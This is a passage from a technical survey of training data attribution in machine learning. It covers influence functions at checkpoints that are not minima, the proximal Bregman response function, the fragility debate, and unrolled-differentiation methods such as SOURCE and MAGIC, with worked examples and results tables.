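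*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) argues for abandoning the inverse Hessian, because deep networks have singular Hessians and because structured approximations such as K-FAC introduce bias. It replaces the inverse with covariances between losses, estimated over a distribution of parameters near the trained model. This avoids Kronecker factors but still requires a way to keep the parameters near the trained model. If the loss is quadratic and a Gaussian penalty keeps them there, the covariance of the parameters is proportional to a damped inverse Hessian, and the strength of the penalty determines $\lambda$.

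## Influence functions at a checkpoint that is not a minimum

The influence-function formula is derived for a model at a minimum of the training loss. Developers usually stop training earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The formula still gives a number at such a checkpoint, but it is unclear what that number estimates, even if the inverse Hessian is accurate.

### Stopping the three-point mean early

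Suppose training on the points 1, 2 and 6 stops at $\theta=2$ instead of reaching the mean, 3. The average gradient is $2-3=-1$, the gradient for the point 6 is $2-6=-4$, and the second derivative is still 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing 6 changes $\theta$ by $\frac13\cdot1\cdot(-4)=-1.33$. None of the obvious retraining experiments gives this answer:

| Comparison | θ with 6 | θ without 6 | Change |
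|---|---|---|---|
| Formula at θ = 2 | 2 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| Train on from 2 without 6, to convergence | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Retrain from 0 for the same number of steps | 2 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Train both models to convergence | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Continuing training from $\theta = 2$ without the point 6 combines the effect of finishing the training, which would move $\theta$ by $+1$, with the effect of then removing 6, which moves it by $-1.5$. For the third row, we assume that the original run started from 0 and covered two thirds of the distance to 3. Without 6, the same number of steps covers two thirds of the distance to 1.5.

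The algebra shows what went wrong. Let $\theta_s$ be the checkpoint, $g$ the average training gradient there, and $g_z$ and $H_z$ the gradient and second derivative of the loss on example $z$. If the losses are quadratic, then giving $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ puts the minimum at

$$\theta_s-(H+\epsilon H_z)^{-1}(g+\epsilon g_z).$$

At $\epsilon=0$ this is $\theta_s-H^{-1}g$, where training would have ended, and not the checkpoint. Its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is

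$$-H^{-1}\big(g_z-H_zH^{-1}g\big).$$

The influence function keeps only $g_z$ inside the brackets. In the example, the full bracket is $-4+1=-3$, which is the gradient of the point 6 at the true optimum. So the formula leaves out the movement from finishing training, and it takes the gradient of $z$ at the checkpoint instead of at the optimum.

Because all three points have the same curvature, the second error is the same for each. At $\theta=2$, the predicted effects of removing 1, 2 and 6 are 0.33, 0 and $-1.33$, each 0.33 lower than at the optimum, so the differences between points are unchanged. Koh and Liang's argument about early stopping holds exactly in this case, but it can fail when examples differ in curvature. If two examples have gradients of 2 and 3 at the optimum and curvatures of 1 and 4, their gradients half a unit below the optimum are 1.5 and 1, which reverses their ranking.

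If the checkpoint is a minimum, the training gradients add up to zero, so the scores of all the training examples for a given query do too. Here the scores add up to $-1$, an easily checked sign that the checkpoint is not a minimum.

### Flat directions and negative curvature

When estimating a mean, the loss has positive curvature, so the only problem is that the gradient is not zero at the checkpoint. A network's Hessian may also be singular or indefinite, and these problems need different remedies.

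A Hessian can be singular even at an exact minimum, for example when the data do not determine all the parameters. Many parameter settings then minimize the loss, and the one that training reaches depends on where it started. Bae and colleagues call retraining from the original initialization a cold start and continuing from the trained parameters a warm start. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent converges to the minimum nearest its starting point, so cold and warm starts can reach different minima.

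Suppose a model has two weights that both start at 0. Example A pulls $w_1$ towards 1, example B pulls $w_2$ towards 2, and training ends at $(1,2)$. Without B, the loss is flat in $w_2$, so retraining from the trained weights (a warm start) leaves $w_2$ at 2, while retraining from the initial weights (a cold start) leaves it at 0. B's gradient is zero at $(1,2)$, so its influence score is also zero. This score is correct for the warm start but misses the change of $-2$ in $w_2$ under the cold start.

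If the Hessian is singular before any removal, damping gives a reasonable answer to the warm-start question. With the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ and squared error or cross-entropy, every training example's gradient lies in directions where $G$ has nonzero curvature. The predicted parameter change therefore approaches a finite limit as the damping $\lambda$ goes to zero, with no movement in the flat directions.

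An indefinite Hessian is a worse problem, because its inverse may exist and give a misleading answer. Suppose the curvature in some direction is $-0.5$ and the average gradient there is zero. If an example with a gradient of 1 is removed, gradient descent moves the parameters in the positive direction and keeps going. The formula predicts a change of $-2/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, because it tracks the stationary point, which is a maximum along that direction.

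Damping helps only if $\lambda$ is well above the magnitude of the negative curvature. With $\lambda=0.6$, a direction with curvature $-0.5$ has a damped curvature of 0.1. The sign is right, but the formula multiplies this direction by 10, while it multiplies a direction with curvature $+0.5$ by only 0.91. This is one reason most methods use $G$ instead.

### An objective that the checkpoint does minimize

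Bae and colleagues leave the checkpoint where it is and replace the training loss with an objective that has a minimum there. They measure how far each output has moved from its current value with a Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its linear approximation at the current output:

$$D_i(f,f^s)=\ell(f,y_i)-\ell(f^s,y_i)-\nabla_f\ell(f^s,y_i)^\top(f-f^s).$$

If the loss is convex in the outputs, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimize

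$$\frac1n\sum_i D_i\big(f_i(\theta),f_i(\theta_s)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon=-1/n$ stands for removing $z$. The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to their current values, the second changes the loss on $z$, and the last keeps the parameters close to the checkpoint.

For squared error, $D_i$ is half the squared distance between the new and current outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current and new predicted probabilities. The observed label cancels in both cases. Up to a constant, the first term is the training loss with the labels replaced by the checkpoint's predictions, which the checkpoint fits perfectly.

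The influence formula follows by the same steps as the original derivation. The gradient of $D_i$ with respect to the parameters is

$$J_i(\theta)^\top\big[\nabla_f\ell(f_i(\theta),y_i)-\nabla_f\ell(f_i(\theta_s),y_i)\big],$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the outputs. The bracket is zero at $\theta_s$, so the stationarity condition holds at $\epsilon=0$ however early training stopped. Differentiating again with the product rule gives two terms. The one with the derivative of $J_i$ still contains the bracket and vanishes, which leaves $J_i^\top A_iJ_i$. Averaged over examples, this is $G$, and the proximity penalty adds $\lambda I$. Differentiating the stationarity condition with respect to $\epsilon$ then gives

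$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

This is the damped Gauss-Newton influence function.

In the stopped mean example, the PBRF without damping minimizes $\frac12(\theta-2)^2-\frac13\cdot\frac12(\theta-6)^2$. The derivative, $(\theta-2)-(\theta-6)/3$, is zero at $\theta=0$, a change of $-2$. The formula gives only the first-order part of this change, $-1.33$, which is two thirds of the total. That fraction equals one minus the leverage, as it did at the optimum.

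The change of $-2$ is larger than any of the retraining effects in the table because the PBRF does not quite remove the point. It keeps all three points but changes their labels to 2, then subtracts the removed point's loss with its original label, 6. For that point, the curvatures of the two losses cancel, leaving a constant push away from 6. If training had finished at $\theta=3$, the PBRF's minimum would be 1.5, the same as for retraining.

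### Whether this makes the Gauss-Newton matrix exact

$G$ is exact for the PBRF because the Bregman divergence subtracts a linear term from each loss. Averaged over the training set, this term has gradient $g$ and second derivative $R$ at the checkpoint, where $R$ is the part of the Hessian that $G$ leaves out. Subtracting the term therefore removes both the leftover gradient and $R$.

Removing the leftover gradient does not require removing $R$. The objective $J(\theta)-g^\top(\theta-\theta_s)$ is also stationary at the checkpoint, and its second derivative is the full Hessian. But if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the checkpoint is a saddle point or a maximum of this objective. The Bregman divergence avoids this by changing the training targets. In the two-weight network with a label of 4 and an output of 1, it replaces the label with 1, so the error and $R$ are zero and the undamped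 score for the output gradient is 1 instead of $-2$.

So the PBRF changes the target, and $G$ is exact for the new one. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) weight example texts by influence to steer a language model's activations towards a concept, and justify the damped Gauss-Newton matrix by its exact relation to the PBRF. The argument is sound, but it does not show that ignoring $R$ is harmless for predicting the results of retraining. Hong and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy from replacing the Hessian with $G$ was largest early in training, when checkpoints are furthest from a minimum and the PBRF is most needed as a justification.

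Bae and colleagues also computed influence with the true Hessian on four datasets. As the derivation predicts, these estimates had a lower rank correlation with the PBRF, between 0.71 and 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for estimates using $G$. Neither version reliably predicted the results of cold-start retraining.

### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Bae and colleagues used the PBRF to work out where the mismatch with retraining comes from. They trained each network for a set number of epochs, $K$, and chose 20 training examples at random. For each example they computed six versions of the model without it, each differing from the previous one in a single respect:

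1. Cold start: train from the original initialization for $1.5K$ epochs.
2. Warm start: train from the checkpoint for another $K/2$ epochs.
3. Proximal warm start: do the same with the penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$.
4. PBRF: replace the training loss with the Bregman divergence.
5. Linearized PBRF: treat the outputs as linear in the parameters and the divergence as quadratic.
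6. Influence estimate: solve the resulting linear system approximately with LiSSA.

To limit random variation, the cold start used the original batch order for its first $K$ epochs. Bae and colleagues measure each difference as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. They call the first three differences "gaps", because they separate the answers to different questions, and use "error" only for the last two.

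| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, Energy | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
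| LeNet, MNIST | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.4 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

Concrete and Energy are small regression datasets, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text. LeNet, AlexNet, VGG13 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, their proximity gaps were between 4.4 and 6.5 and their non-convergence gaps were between 2.9 and 6.0, while linearization and solver error never exceeded 0.08. For logistic regression on two medical datasets, all five differences were zero to three decimal places. Distances in different rows are not comparable, because the outputs differ in number and scale.

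The importance of each of the three gaps varies by network. The proximity gap was tiny for AlexNet on MNIST and for most of the fully connected networks. The non-convergence gap was largest for the transformer, which Bae and colleagues trained for only 10 epochs because it overfitted. The errors were also largest relative to the gaps for the transformer, whose linearization error was about a sixth the size of its smallest gap. The transformer had only two layers, so the table provides little evidence about linearization in large language models.

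The distances also do not show how much each step contributes to the total mismatch, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel. In the stopped mean example, a converged retraining ends at 1.5, the PBRF at 0 and the formula at 0.67. The non-convergence gap of 1.5 and the linearization error of 0.67 add up to 2.17, but the formula is only 0.83 from the retrained value. On MNIST, the fully connected network's warm-start and non-convergence gaps are nearly equal, at 0.208 and 0.211, and could partly cancel in the same way. Both gaps also varied between removals, with a spread more than three times the average.

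Part of the non-convergence gap does not depend on which example is removed. Every warm start includes extra training, so all 20 models share much of the resulting change. Bae and colleagues removed one point from the training data of a partly trained classifier with two-dimensional inputs. Influence functions changed the decision boundary near that point, while a warm start shifted the whole boundary to fit the remaining points better. They consider the extra training a nuisance, and say influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining to the extent that this training causes the mismatch between the two.

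An additional experiment separates the two effects. Two-stage retraining continues from the checkpoint twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and subtracts the first result from the second. In the stopped mean example, this gives $1.5-3=-1.5$. The table shows how well Hessian-based influence correlated (Pearson) with each kind of retraining for fully connected networks:

| Dataset | Cold start | Warm start | Two-stage | PBRF |
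|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | −0.16 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | −0.19 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The rank correlations in the two-stage column were between 0.52 and 0.75, each based on 20 removals. In one respect, this is the most encouraging result in the study. Both runs train on the real loss with the real labels, so the result shows that influence scores can track an actual effect of removing an example once the extra training is taken out.

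### Width, depth, training time and damping

Bae and colleagues then varied one factor at a time in a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on a tenth of MNIST.

Increasing the width from 16 to 8,192 units reduced the linearization error, as expected if wide networks behave more linearly. Changing the depth from 1 to 15 layers had no strong effect on the five differences. Increasing training from 100 to 9,000 epochs reduced the non-convergence gap, probably because the remaining gradient shrank. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced all five differences because it makes the loss more like a strictly convex function with a single minimum.

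More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. This helps explain why Koh and Liang had reported more accurate results from LiSSA than from the conjugate gradient method. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to Koh and Liang's software, which used different damping for the two solvers, so the solvers were approximating different targets.

In tests that removed between 10% and 90% of the training set, removing more data sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. These results therefore matter for predictions about large groups of examples. Good agreement with the PBRF for a single example does not carry over to removing half the data, as is done when computing the linear datamodeling score.

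### Testing EK-FAC against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to validate influence estimates for language models, where retraining without individual sequences would have taken far too much compute. They compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with a plain dot product of gradients, which replaces $G$ with the identity matrix. The smaller tests used fully connected networks on Concrete, Energy, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each of 10 random test points, they computed the influence of 500 random training examples on the loss at that point and correlated these estimates with the PBRF, which they optimized to convergence.

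They repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters and five queries. They approximated the PBRF with many steps of the Adam optimizer, because they could not be confident of solving the problem accurately at that size. EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the dot product did in every test. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and took much less time for several queries.

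The researchers searched 100,000 training sequences for those with the most influence on a completion stating that inflation is often measured with the Consumer Price Index. Key terms from the query appeared in 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences, compared with 10 of the dot product's. This also makes EK-FAC's results more plausible, but a sequence can share words with a query without affecting the model's answer.

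The validation measures how accurately EK-FAC approximates the PBRF. It cannot detect errors that come from the PBRF itself, because the PBRF already incorporates the Gauss-Newton matrix, the damping and the unconverged checkpoint. The damping was also fairly strong, at a tenth of the average fitted curvature in each layer. If a few directions hold most of a layer's curvature, damping of this size exceeds the curvature in most of the others, so the validation may be a weak test of EK-FAC's accuracy there. Grosse and colleagues state that they do not address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they want to understand.

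### The dispute over fragility

The PBRF was a response to Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), who, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates for neural networks with leave-one-out retraining. They argued that the estimates' accuracy depended strongly on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, the method for computing the inverse product and even the choice of test point. They concluded that the estimates are often "fragile" and "erroneous".

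Bae and colleagues confirmed the mismatch. For one fully connected network, the estimates had a correlation of 0.03 with retraining, compared with 0.999 for logistic regression. But their correlation with the PBRF was 0.97, so Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. Their decomposition explains some of the earlier findings better than others. Weight decay brings the loss closer to the conditions of the derivation, and a change of solver can also change the damping. But Bae and colleagues did not find the strong relationship with depth that Basu and colleagues had reported.

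Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, first checked influence functions under conditions where the convexity assumptions hold, then analysed the metrics and procedures that researchers use for validation. They concluded that these procedures may cause the observed fragility. If so, the failure to predict retraining may be smaller than it looked. This reply differs from that of Bae and colleagues, who accept the failure and explain it, but the two are compatible. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) describes classical influence functions as often unreliable in deep networks, but notes that some reported failures can depend on the evaluation protocol.

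Later experiments give Epifano and colleagues some support. Training noise can hide the effect of removing a single example, so even a perfect estimate of that effect may not match the result of one retraining run. When Wang and colleagues averaged out much of this noise, influence scores from a single model reached a linear datamodeling score of around 0.5 in many settings. That is far from perfect, but it is hard to reconcile with correlations near zero. "Fragile" therefore fairly describes predictions about single removals when they are checked against single runs, but it is too strong for influence functions in general.

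### Whether the PBRF is worth estimating

The best argument for the PBRF is that researchers can compute it at any checkpoint, converged or not, by further optimizing the trained model. They can then use it to measure the error of a solver or a curvature approximation without the randomness of training from scratch. Earlier studies had to impose strong regularization or train to convergence to get a usable comparison, and people don't usually train networks either way.

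Many uses of influence functions also do not require predicting the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues randomly relabelled a tenth of an MNIST subset and ranked every example by how much removing it would change its own loss. With PBRF scores, checking the top 20% of the ranking found over 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions worked similarly well. The only baseline was checking images at random. Sorting them by training loss is simpler and might have found many of the same mislabelled images.

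The question of what would have happened without some of the data is about training history, but the PBRF uses only the final checkpoint. In the model with two weights, example B was the sole reason that $w_2$ became 2, but the PBRF assigns it no effect because the model now fits it perfectly. The PBRF likewise assigns almost no effect to any example that the model learned from early in training and that has had almost no gradient since. Two copies of the same text get identical scores, even if training used one only in the first thousand steps and the other only in the last thousand.

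Grosse and colleagues expect the approach to miss important nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's representations. If a group of examples triggered such a change, training without them might have produced a very different model, but the PBRF penalizes any solution whose outputs or weights move far from the current ones. They consider fine-tuning even harder because it leaves many parameters undetermined, so the solution reached depends heavily on the optimizer, and current influence functions do not model this dependence.

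The PBRF is therefore a good target for checking the numerical part of an influence estimate and for studying how the current model would respond to a small change in one example's weight. It is a poor substitute for retraining for explaining why a model acquired a behaviour, particularly if the relevant data came early in training. That explanation requires information from the training run, which unrolled differentiation supplies by following an example's effect through the training steps.

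## Differentiating through training instead of assuming convergence

Unrolled differentiation treats a training run as one long calculation and differentiates the final parameters with respect to the weight of one training example. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, so it applies to any checkpoint. But the result depends on every training step, which makes it much harder to compute.

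### Following one example through gradient descent

Suppose gradient descent runs on the full training set with learning rate $\eta_t$, and example $z$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$ as before. Each step is then

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\big[\nabla J(\theta_t)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\big].$$

Let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. The initial parameters do not depend on the data, so $r_0=0$, and differentiating the update gives

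$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The last term is the push that $z$ gives the parameters at this step. The matrix in front of $r_t$ carries earlier pushes forward, shrinking them where the loss curves upward, leaving them alone where it is flat and amplifying them where it curves downward. After $T$ steps, the predicted effect of removing $z$ is $-r_T/n$. With mini-batches, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch and $z$ pushes only on the steps whose batch contains it, so the order of the data affects the score.

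The mean of 1, 2 and 6 shows the difference from the static formula, which uses only the final checkpoint. Take steps so small that training becomes continuous, and measure training time as the learning rate times the number of steps. Starting from 0, $\theta$ reaches 2 at time $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. For the point 6, the recursion becomes $dr/dt=-r-(\theta-6)$, with solution

$$r(t)=3(1-e^{-t})+3te^{-t}.$$

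This is 3.10 when training stops, so the predicted effect of removing 6 is $-1.03$, compared with $-1.33$ from the static formula. As training time grows, the prediction approaches $-1.0$, the influence function's value at the optimum.

The rate of $-1.03$ is correct for small changes in weight, so lowering the weight of 6 by 1% lowers $\theta$ by 0.0103. Unrolling applies the same rate to full removal, which is a larger change. If we drop 6 but keep dividing the gradients by three, training for the same time gives $\theta = 0.78$, a change of $-1.22$. The change of $-1.0$ in the previous section came from averaging over the two remaining points. The static score happens to be closer to $-1.22$ than the unrolled score because its error from assuming convergence partly offsets its error from linearizing the removal.

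This linearization can also hide almost all of an example's effect. In the model where example B alone moves $w_2$ from 0 to 2, unrolling predicts that removing B will change $w_2$ by $-0.07$ after 10 units of training, while retraining without B from the same start changes it by $-1.99$. The prediction is small because $w_2$ would still have time to get close to 2 if B's weight were slightly lower. After only 2 units of training, the predicted change is $-0.74$ and the true change is $-1.26$. Unrolling therefore accounts for some of the training history that the static formula ignores, but it doesn't recover the full effect of examples that nothing else in the data can replace.

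### When unrolling gives the influence function

Suppose the parameters converge to a point $\hat\theta$ where all eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ are positive, and the learning rate $\eta$ is constant and less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Near $\hat\theta$, multiplying by $I-\eta H$ then shrinks every vector, so the contributions from early steps decay to zero. The sensitivity $r$ converges to the value that another step leaves unchanged, which satisfies $Hr=-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Solving for $r$ gives the influence function.

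This argument uses the curvature only near the end of the run, so the loss can have other minima and negative curvature elsewhere. But if some direction is flat at $\hat\theta$, old pushes along it never fade, and $r$ depends on the whole run. The same happens if training stops early, or if the learning rate falls so fast that total training time stays finite.

With random batches and a constant learning rate, the parameters keep fluctuating rather than settling at a single point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore track $\theta_t$ and $r_t$ together. If each step draws its batch independently from the same distribution, the pair forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. They analyse the distribution this chain approaches and prove that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training, under assumptions that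 do not require a convex loss.

The theorem gives a better reason to expect influence functions to work on neural networks than the original derivation, which assumes convexity. But the theorem concerns the limit of long training, and real runs may stop far short of that limit in directions of low curvature.

### Finite training acts like damping

Consider a direction with curvature $s$ in which the example's gradient is always 1. After training time $\tau$, the size of the sensitivity is

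$$\frac{1-e^{-s\tau}}{s}.$$

At curvature 0.01, the static formula gives 100. Ten units of training give only 9.5, because the parameters have moved about a tenth of the way to convergence. Adding damping of 0.1 to the static formula gives 9.1, which is almost the same.

| Curvature s | Static formula, 1/s | Ten units of training | Damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
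| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 0 | infinite | 10 | 10 |
| −0.05 | −20 | 13 | 20 |

Finite training therefore acts like damping of about $1/\tau$, as does stopping an iterative solver early. It also gives a sensible answer when curvature is mildly negative, as the last row shows.

### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

In a real run, neither the curvature nor the gradient is constant. Computing the recursion exactly by working backwards, in the obvious way, means storing the parameters from every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest network on which anyone had done this by 2024 had about 300,000 parameters. The paper's own method, SOURCE, needs only a handful of checkpoints:

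1. Divide the run into a few segments, such as early, middle and late training.
2. Within each segment, hold the curvature matrix, the example's gradient and the learning rate constant at their average values.
3. Multiply the average gradient by $(1-e^{-s\tau})/s$ in each direction, where $\tau$ is the segment's training time.
4. For every later segment, multiply the result by that segment's $e^{-s\tau}$, the fraction of the effect that survives further training.
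5. Add up the segments and take the dot product with the query gradient at the final checkpoint.

If a later segment lasts 5 units of training time, 0.7% of an earlier effect remains in a direction of curvature 1, compared with 95% in a direction of curvature 0.01. A user can score each segment separately, so two copies of the same text seen at different stages of training can get different scores. Within a segment, SOURCE averages over the positions where the example might have appeared.

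SOURCE keeps the EK-FAC approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix. This simplifies step 3, because EK-FAC already supplies eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and it avoids the exponential growth that negative curvature would cause. But SOURCE also omits the cross-layer blocks and has the same eigenvector errors as EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues point out that their preconditioned solver can refine this part of SOURCE too. For models trained with AdamW, SOURCE approximates the exponential factor even more crudely, using only a diagonal estimate of the curvature.

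They tested SOURCE on a three-layer fully connected network, trained for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST. These are the linear datamodeling scores (LDS), measured on models retrained on random halves of the data:

| Method | Scores from one model | Averaged over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE, three segments | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, averaging the parameters in each segment | 0.42 | 0.48 |
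| EK-FAC influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Hydra: unrolling with all curvature set to zero | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Hydra scores low even though it also uses the training history. It leaves out curvature, so in its estimate the effect of each update lasts undiminished to the end of the run. Knowing when an example appeared therefore helps little without a reasonable estimate of how later training changes its effect.

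The gap between SOURCE and the influence function may be partly due to damping. The run took about 1,900 steps at an effective learning rate of 0.3, including momentum. For a single segment, this is equivalent to damping of about 0.002, whereas the influence-function baseline used $10^{-8}$. A version of SOURCE with one segment, which is close to an influence function with the right damping, was also effective, and adding segments typically raised the LDS further. A baseline with matched damping would have shown how much of the improvement requires any training history.

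The better evidence for unrolling comes from models that had clearly not converged. In a test with 30% of the labels corrupted and only three epochs of training, influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that adds up dot products of gradients over checkpoints, while SOURCE did best. SOURCE also beat influence functions in linear and logistic regression after three epochs, by a margin that shrank with longer training. Those losses are convex, so the lack of convergence is the natural explanation. SOURCE also did well at tracing a final model's behaviour to the first of two datasets used in sequence. The main exception was ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where SOURCE did not have the highest LDS when all methods averaged over ten models.

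### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, drop the averaging and compute the derivative exactly. Their method runs the recursion backwards. It starts from the query gradient $u_T=\nabla m(\theta_T)$ and, for each step from the last to the first, does two things:

$$\text{add } -\eta_t\,u_{t+1}^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\ \text{to the score of every } z \text{ used at step } t,\qquad u_t=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,u_{t+1}.$$

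These formulas are for plain gradient descent. For Adam and similar optimizers, the calculation also differentiates through the running averages the optimizer keeps. One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for one query. The forward recursion that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use instead follows one example or group of examples. It needs no stored history, and its result can be used for any number of queries.

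The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. The REPLAY algorithm saves only about $\log T$ of them at a time and recomputes the rest, using $T+T\log T$ training steps. The method uses no Kronecker factorization, damping or Gauss-Newton substitution. Apart from rounding, the error comes from treating the output as linear in the example weights.

Differentiating through training is only useful if training responds smoothly to the data weights, meaning that the derivative changes little when the weights do. Many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense, and Ilyas and Engstrom modify those until they are. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the initialization, but the attribution then omits the data used in those steps.

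The tests of MAGIC removed random subsets of the training data and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS) for ResNet-9 was 0.96, while the baselines, EK-FAC influence and TRAK, reached 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the baselines did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the baselines' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the removed share rose towards 20%, as expected of a linear approximation.

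These scores are not comparable with SOURCE's 0.46. Removing 1% of the data is a much smaller change than removing half, and MAGIC predicted the response of one particular run.

### One model or the average of many

Suppose that removing an example lowers a query's loss by 0.3 with half of all random seeds and raises it by 0.1 with the other half. A perfect fixed-seed score is $-0.3$ or $+0.1$, depending on the seed. A perfect seed-averaged score is $-0.1$, which is wrong for every individual model. The fixed-seed score is useful for studying a model that already exists, for example to find out whether this example caused a particular output. A developer deciding what to leave out before training a new model needs the average.

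Averaging fixed-seed scores over many seeds gives the seed-averaged score, but the average does not determine the score for any individual seed. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore consider the fixed-seed problem harder. It also has no retraining noise, because the evaluator repeats the same random choices, so an LDS near 1 is attainable. MAGIC computes a more accurate derivative than EK-FAC influence and also uses information about the run being predicted, including the data order, which EK-FAC influence does not use. A comparison against outcomes averaged over seeds would be fairer to the static methods.

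Fixed-seed scores from many training runs can also be combined to approximate the distribution of a model's outputs after training data is removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did this by applying unrolled predictions to many runs of a small regression network. The resulting distribution was closer to the one from actual retraining than the original models' outputs were, in both mean and overall shape.

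### Errors that remain after dropping convergence

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, sort the remaining errors into three categories:

- configuration errors, where the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one;
- algorithm errors, from approximations such as linearizing the effect of a removal;
- system errors, from rounding and from graphics processors that do not give identical results each time.

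System errors were found to be small. The largest configuration error came from the optimizer. Earlier formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most modern models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and divides the first by the square root of the second. Removing an example changes both averages, so the removal affects later updates even where $I-\eta_tH_t$ would carry nothing forward. Unlike SGD's update, AdamW's is also nonlinear in the gradient.

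Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. In their test, an example is missing from a single update and the rest of the run is unchanged. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried:

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
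| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The AdamW formula was better in every setting, but it was still poor at high learning rates. For the two MNIST networks, the learning rate mattered at least as much as the choice of formula. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that each step adds a linearization error that grows with the size of the step, and these errors accumulate until the end of the run. Scores are therefore least accurate for examples that the model saw early, which are also the examples for which a static score is least informative.

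They attribute the remaining error mainly to linearization, but the curvature approximation may also contribute. Their efficient SGD formula replaces each Hessian with the empirical Fisher, although they describe it as a Gauss-Newton approximation. The AdamW version probably uses the same substitution, because it extends the same calculation. If so, some of the error would remain no matter how little data is removed.

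### Long runs, small batches and unstable derivatives

MAGIC avoids both the optimizer mismatch and the curvature approximation, so its failures can be attributed to linearization alone. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models that learned multistep arithmetic from scratch, training on equal parts web text and synthetic problems.

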